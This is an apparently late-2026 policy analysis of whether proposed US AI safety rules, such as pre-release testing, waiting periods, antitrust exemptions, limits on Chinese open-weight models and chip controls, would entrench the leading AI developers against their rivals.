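| China's export controls on AI | Chinese developers | Only for models already published | Stronger, if they cover weights | Proposed by China |

Two other federal efforts compete with Anthropic's draft. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

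Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two academics who disagree about what will happen next. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and President Trump to veto the result. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. In either case the bills will probably change, so any assessment of the current versions is provisional.

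### Amodei's principles: tests, evaluators and blocking

Amodei's outline of 30 November is for companies at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They would have to:

- assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, begin using it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents
- submit it to government agencies or licensed organisations for testing, with the government able to block releases and internal training
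- give independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has
- wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones
- meet safety and security standards matched to the model's capabilities, or face a block.

Followers are near the frontier, so the exact threshold matters. Anthropic's sample legislation set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 training operations, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that puts today's frontier models at about 10^27. That threshold alone would cover many followers. But the framework behind the draft also has a financial test of $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Moonshot's revenue is too low to meet the test, so the company would be exempt unless its research spending reached $1 billion. Dropping the financial test would therefore do more to entrench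 the leaders than any plausible change in the number of operations.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that a company trying to reach the frontier would have the same overhead as Anthropic, which has just raised $81 billion on the stock market, but a fraction of the money. With the financial test, the rules cover only companies large enough to pay for audits. Access to evaluators could be a bigger problem. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. If only a few organisations can do such work, a leading company may have evaluators at its offices while a newcomer waits for one to become free.

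The choice of evaluators matters too. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator whose main client is a leading developer might also have to judge that developer's rival. Hot Air claims that Anthropic's associates effectively control all the outside auditors. Much of its evidence is insinuation about people's private lives, but its demand that somebody check who owns and funds the evaluators is reasonable.

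The security standards could exclude followers by accident. If the regulator required strong protection against theft for the weights of models above a certain capability, closed developers could comply, but developers that publish their weights could not, however safe their models were in other respects. Amodei rejects a ban on open weights, so he may not want this result, but a regulator that applied such a standard literally would produce it.

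Hot Air also complains that the proposed law would bind only American companies. If so, it would put the leading American companies at a disadvantage against Moonshot and DeepSeek. Amodei's answer, in the passage Stanton quotes, is to combine the domestic rules with chip controls, blocks on Chinese access to data centres and a crackdown on distillation. The domestic rules should therefore be judged together with these controls, which restrict the Chinese companies that the domestic rules don't cover.

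### How much lead a waiting period would use up

The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and the regulator could extend it. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

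Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Freedom Bunker adds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a large share of any company's lead. But a 90-day wait doesn't delay the next release by 90 days, because researchers can keep working with older models. The delay is:

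Delay = length of wait × (1 − research speed without the new model ÷ research speed with it)

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the old speed is 1, the current speed is 2, and it would be 1.2 without AI's contribution to the speed-up. On these rough figures, the company would lose 1 − 1.2 ÷ 2, or 40%, of its research speed during the wait. The table compares the resulting delays with a lead of four months, or 120 days.

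| Wait | Research speed lost during the wait | Delay to the next release | Share of a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 40% | about 6 days | 5% |
| 60 days | 40% | 24 days | 20% |
| 90 days | 40% | 36 days | 30% |
| 90 days | 100% | 90 days | 75% |

The 40% figure is probably too high for current models, since a leader could keep using its older models during a wait and would lose only the newest model's contribution. METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. The last row shows what would happen if AI did all the research and work stopped without the new model. So the wait would set a leader back further as AI research became more automated, which is when Amodei most wants it to apply.

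The delays could also add up. Three models in a year, each 36 days late, would shorten the leaders' lead by 108 days if uncovered followers kept to their own schedules. Followers would probably slow down too, because they learn partly from the leaders' releases. Either way, a wait that applies only to leaders would shorten their lead or leave it unchanged, so it is hard to see how it could entrench them. It might also keep one American leader from pulling far ahead of the others, since the company with the newest model would have to wait first.

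The result changes if the same duties apply to everyone who sells in the American market. Suppose testing, embedded evaluators and secure computing together cost $50 million a year, and that a follower with $300 million in revenue earns 30% of it, or $90 million, from American customers. If it keeps 15 cents of each dollar, those customers bring in $13.5 million in profit, far less than the duty. It would do better to leave the United States. A leader with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion would spend 0.06% of its revenue on the same duty. (The cost, the margin and the American share are invented.)

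American cloud companies could still offer the follower's open-weight models to American customers, unless the rule covered those companies too. Even then, a large cloud company might pay for the tests itself if it could sell enough of the model, so the rule would shut out the follower only if testing cost the cloud companies more than the model was worth to them.

### Antitrust exemptions and the cartel objection

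Amodei's September essay asked the leading developers in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, and he accepted that the plan would need an exemption from the US government, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The leading laboratories have also asked Congress for a "safe harbor" from antitrust liability so that they can cooperate against threats such as theft and distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

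Von Thun's warning about a "safety cartel" applies most directly here. Companies allowed to agree on the pace of research could also use the agreement to release fewer models, charge more or refuse to deal with a newcomer. But an exemption places no duty on followers, so it doesn't meet the condition that a rule must bind the rival. A cartel that slows down or raises prices also helps competitors outside it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all held back for six months, Moonshot would probably gain customers.

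The danger is in combining an exemption with limits on outsiders. Leading companies could then agree on standards among themselves and persuade the government to impose them on everyone else, which is what von Thun fears. An exemption could be less risky if it covered only the exchange of security information and incident reports, required a government observer, and had a fixed end date. But that would exclude agreements on pace, which Amodei considers most useful for safety.

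The Manhattan Institute instead proposes a trade in which companies that use the safe harbor would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once those models had passed independent risk tests. Many hosts could then sell the same American model, and competition among them would push its price towards the cost of computing. This would weaken the leaders' hold on customers, although free models from the richest companies might also hurt a startup such as Mistral. The institute admits that a model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and that few may be both.

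### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

A ban or restriction on Chinese open-weight models would come closest to the protection of incumbents that critics fear, because it would remove the cheap alternative. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese models cost as little as one-thirtieth of what American ones do, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

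Some of the leaders oppose limits. Nearly 150 companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed a letter in July opposing new restrictions on open-weight models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei opposes a ban. Von Thun also opposes closing the market to Chinese products.

Enforcement would be difficult. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so controls work only at the right chokepoints. For a large model, the obvious chokepoint is the hosting company. Few customers have the servers to run a model as big as Kimi K3, so most have to rent access. Limiting American hosts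 would cut them off even though the weights stayed online. The limit would do much less against small models that run on a customer's own computer, and customers in other countries could continue as before.

In July, open-weight models had 36% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and nearly 9% of the spending. If customers had to replace all those tokens at closed-model prices, closed developers' revenue on the gateway would rise by about 56%. If customers moved only what they already spent on open-weight models, it would rise by about 10%. The actual increase would probably be closer to 10%, because much of the cheap work isn't worth doing at six times the price. Both figures overstate the effect of a limit on Chinese models alone, because some open-weight models are American or European.

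A limit on Chinese models could be justified on security grounds and still entrench incumbents. A narrower limit, such as a ban on their use in government or military systems, would address most of the espionage risk and leave nearly all of the commercial market unaffected.

### Chip controls and distillation controls

Chip controls already come closer to meeting the four conditions than any safety law does, and the proposals would tighten those controls. Amodei wants to stop Chinese developers from renting computing abroad to get around them. He has also asked Congress to pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. OpenAI reportedly supports a bipartisan effort in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware.

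The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold computing advantage creates a lag of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens it by 6.5. If each of the four doublings in that advantage counts equally, each adds about 3.25 months. Tighter controls that doubled the computing gap would therefore lengthen the lag from 6.5 months to nearly 10. Halving the benefit of distillation would have the same effect, and ending it would bring the lag to 13 months. These results depend on the institute's estimate, which rests on little evidence.

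That could be a lasting advantage, though only over Chinese developers. Mistral or an American startup could still buy chips, and might pick up some of the customers that Chinese companies lost. Controls can also hurt the leaders. US export restrictions kept two of Anthropic's models offline from 12 June until 1 July.

A crackdown on distillation could affect more followers than its supporters intend. The companies that signed the July letter called distillation an ordinary technique, and the Allen Institute used it for Olmo 3, which shows that small American developers rely on it too. A law against fake accounts and resale of access would target the conduct Anthropic complains about, but a law against training on another model's outputs would also cover American followers, who could not avoid it.

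### China's export controls on its own models

The Chinese government could help the leading American AI companies more than Congress could, by stopping Chinese developers from publishing model weights. According to a headline in The News International, China has proposed tighter AI export controls. Their effect on the American companies depends on whether they cover model weights or only other technology, such as chips and manufacturing equipment.

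Beijing had not decided in August whether to restrict open-weight models, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Some observers took a July speech by Xi Jinping as a commitment to open release, because he called for China to encourage "open source and openness". Webster notes that Xi also called for security and controllability, and that Chinese law gives equal weight to development and security.

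If China did restrict the release of weights, DeepSeek and Moonshot would find its rules harder to escape than an American regulator's, because their staff and owners live in China. Models already published would remain available but would steadily fall behind. Moonshot could perhaps still sell access to a closed model abroad, as OpenAI does, but it would lose the American hosts that now vouch for its models and sign contracts with cautious customers. The leading companies would then gain a great deal from a Chinese rule that none of them had asked for.

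### Designs that reduce the danger, and what they cost

Lawmakers can weaken most of these effects by writing the rules differently, though nearly every change gives up some safety.

**Thresholds.** A revenue or research-spending test exempts small developers, and duties that rise gradually with size avoid a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. But a small company can publish a dangerous model. GLM-5.3, though months behind the frontier, could still turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. If a rule covered only models close to the frontier, equally dangerous models would fall outside it as the frontier advanced. A fixed capability limit would keep covering them, but more and more trailing developers would cross that limit as training became cheaper. Congress therefore cannot write a threshold that fully protects both competition and safety.

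**Free public testing.** If a government centre tests every covered model at public expense, the follower doesn't pay more relative to its size. A fee proportional to revenue would take about 0.1% of the combined $105 billion run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached in August, if testing cost $100 million a year. Staffing would be harder than funding, because the centre would compete with the leaders for the same experts. The centre would also need a deadline so that newcomers didn't wait indefinitely, but if it missed the deadline, an untested model would get through.

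Under the October draft, a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it, whereas under a licence the developer must wait for permission. The draft's approach is much better for a follower with no older model to sell, because such a company would earn nothing while it waited. But it is much worse for safety when the weights are open, because nobody can recall them if the government decides too late. A compromise would require permission only for open-weight releases that fail specific tests.

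**Conditions for releasing open weights.** A regulator could test open-weight models with their refusals removed, since users can remove them anyway, and allow publication if the model gave attackers little they didn't already have. It could also ask a developer to offer the model through its own service for a few weeks before publishing the weights, while software companies fixed the flaws the model could find in their products. These conditions would preserve open-weight competition in most cases. They would also delay developers who are trying to catch up, whose models lose value quickly, and a release could not be undone if the test missed something.

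Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This would protect safety if Congress passes a weak law, but developers may have to satisfy several regulators, a fixed cost that weighs more on smaller firms. Anthropic's October draft would have replaced some state rules with federal ones, which is cheaper for everyone but riskier if the federal standard is poor. States could reduce the trade-off by accepting one another's audits.

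### Signs that entrenchment has begun

A growing gap between covered and uncovered followers would be the best evidence, but it would take years to measure. Other signs might appear sooner:

- Developers hold their revenue or training runs just below a threshold, or sell themselves to a leader when they approach it.
- The regulator takes longer to decide on first-time applicants than on leaders with comparable models, or refuses them more often.
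- Newcomers wait months for a licensed evaluator, while the same few firms serve all the leaders.
- American cloud companies stop offering Chinese models soon after a rule takes effect, and the price of closed models then stops falling.
- Congress or a state removes the revenue test, or lowers it, while keeping the duties the same.
- Investors name a specific rule when they refuse to fund a developer.

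Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A startup may sell itself because it has run out of money, and a regulator may take longer over a newcomer because it hasn't seen the company's safety work before. Prices are especially hard to interpret, since even a large cut like OpenAI's in July may have had nothing to do with followers. The signs would be more convincing if they appeared together, soon after a rule took effect, and only among the developers it covered. Regulators could make this easier to check by publishing how long each decision took and the applicant's size.
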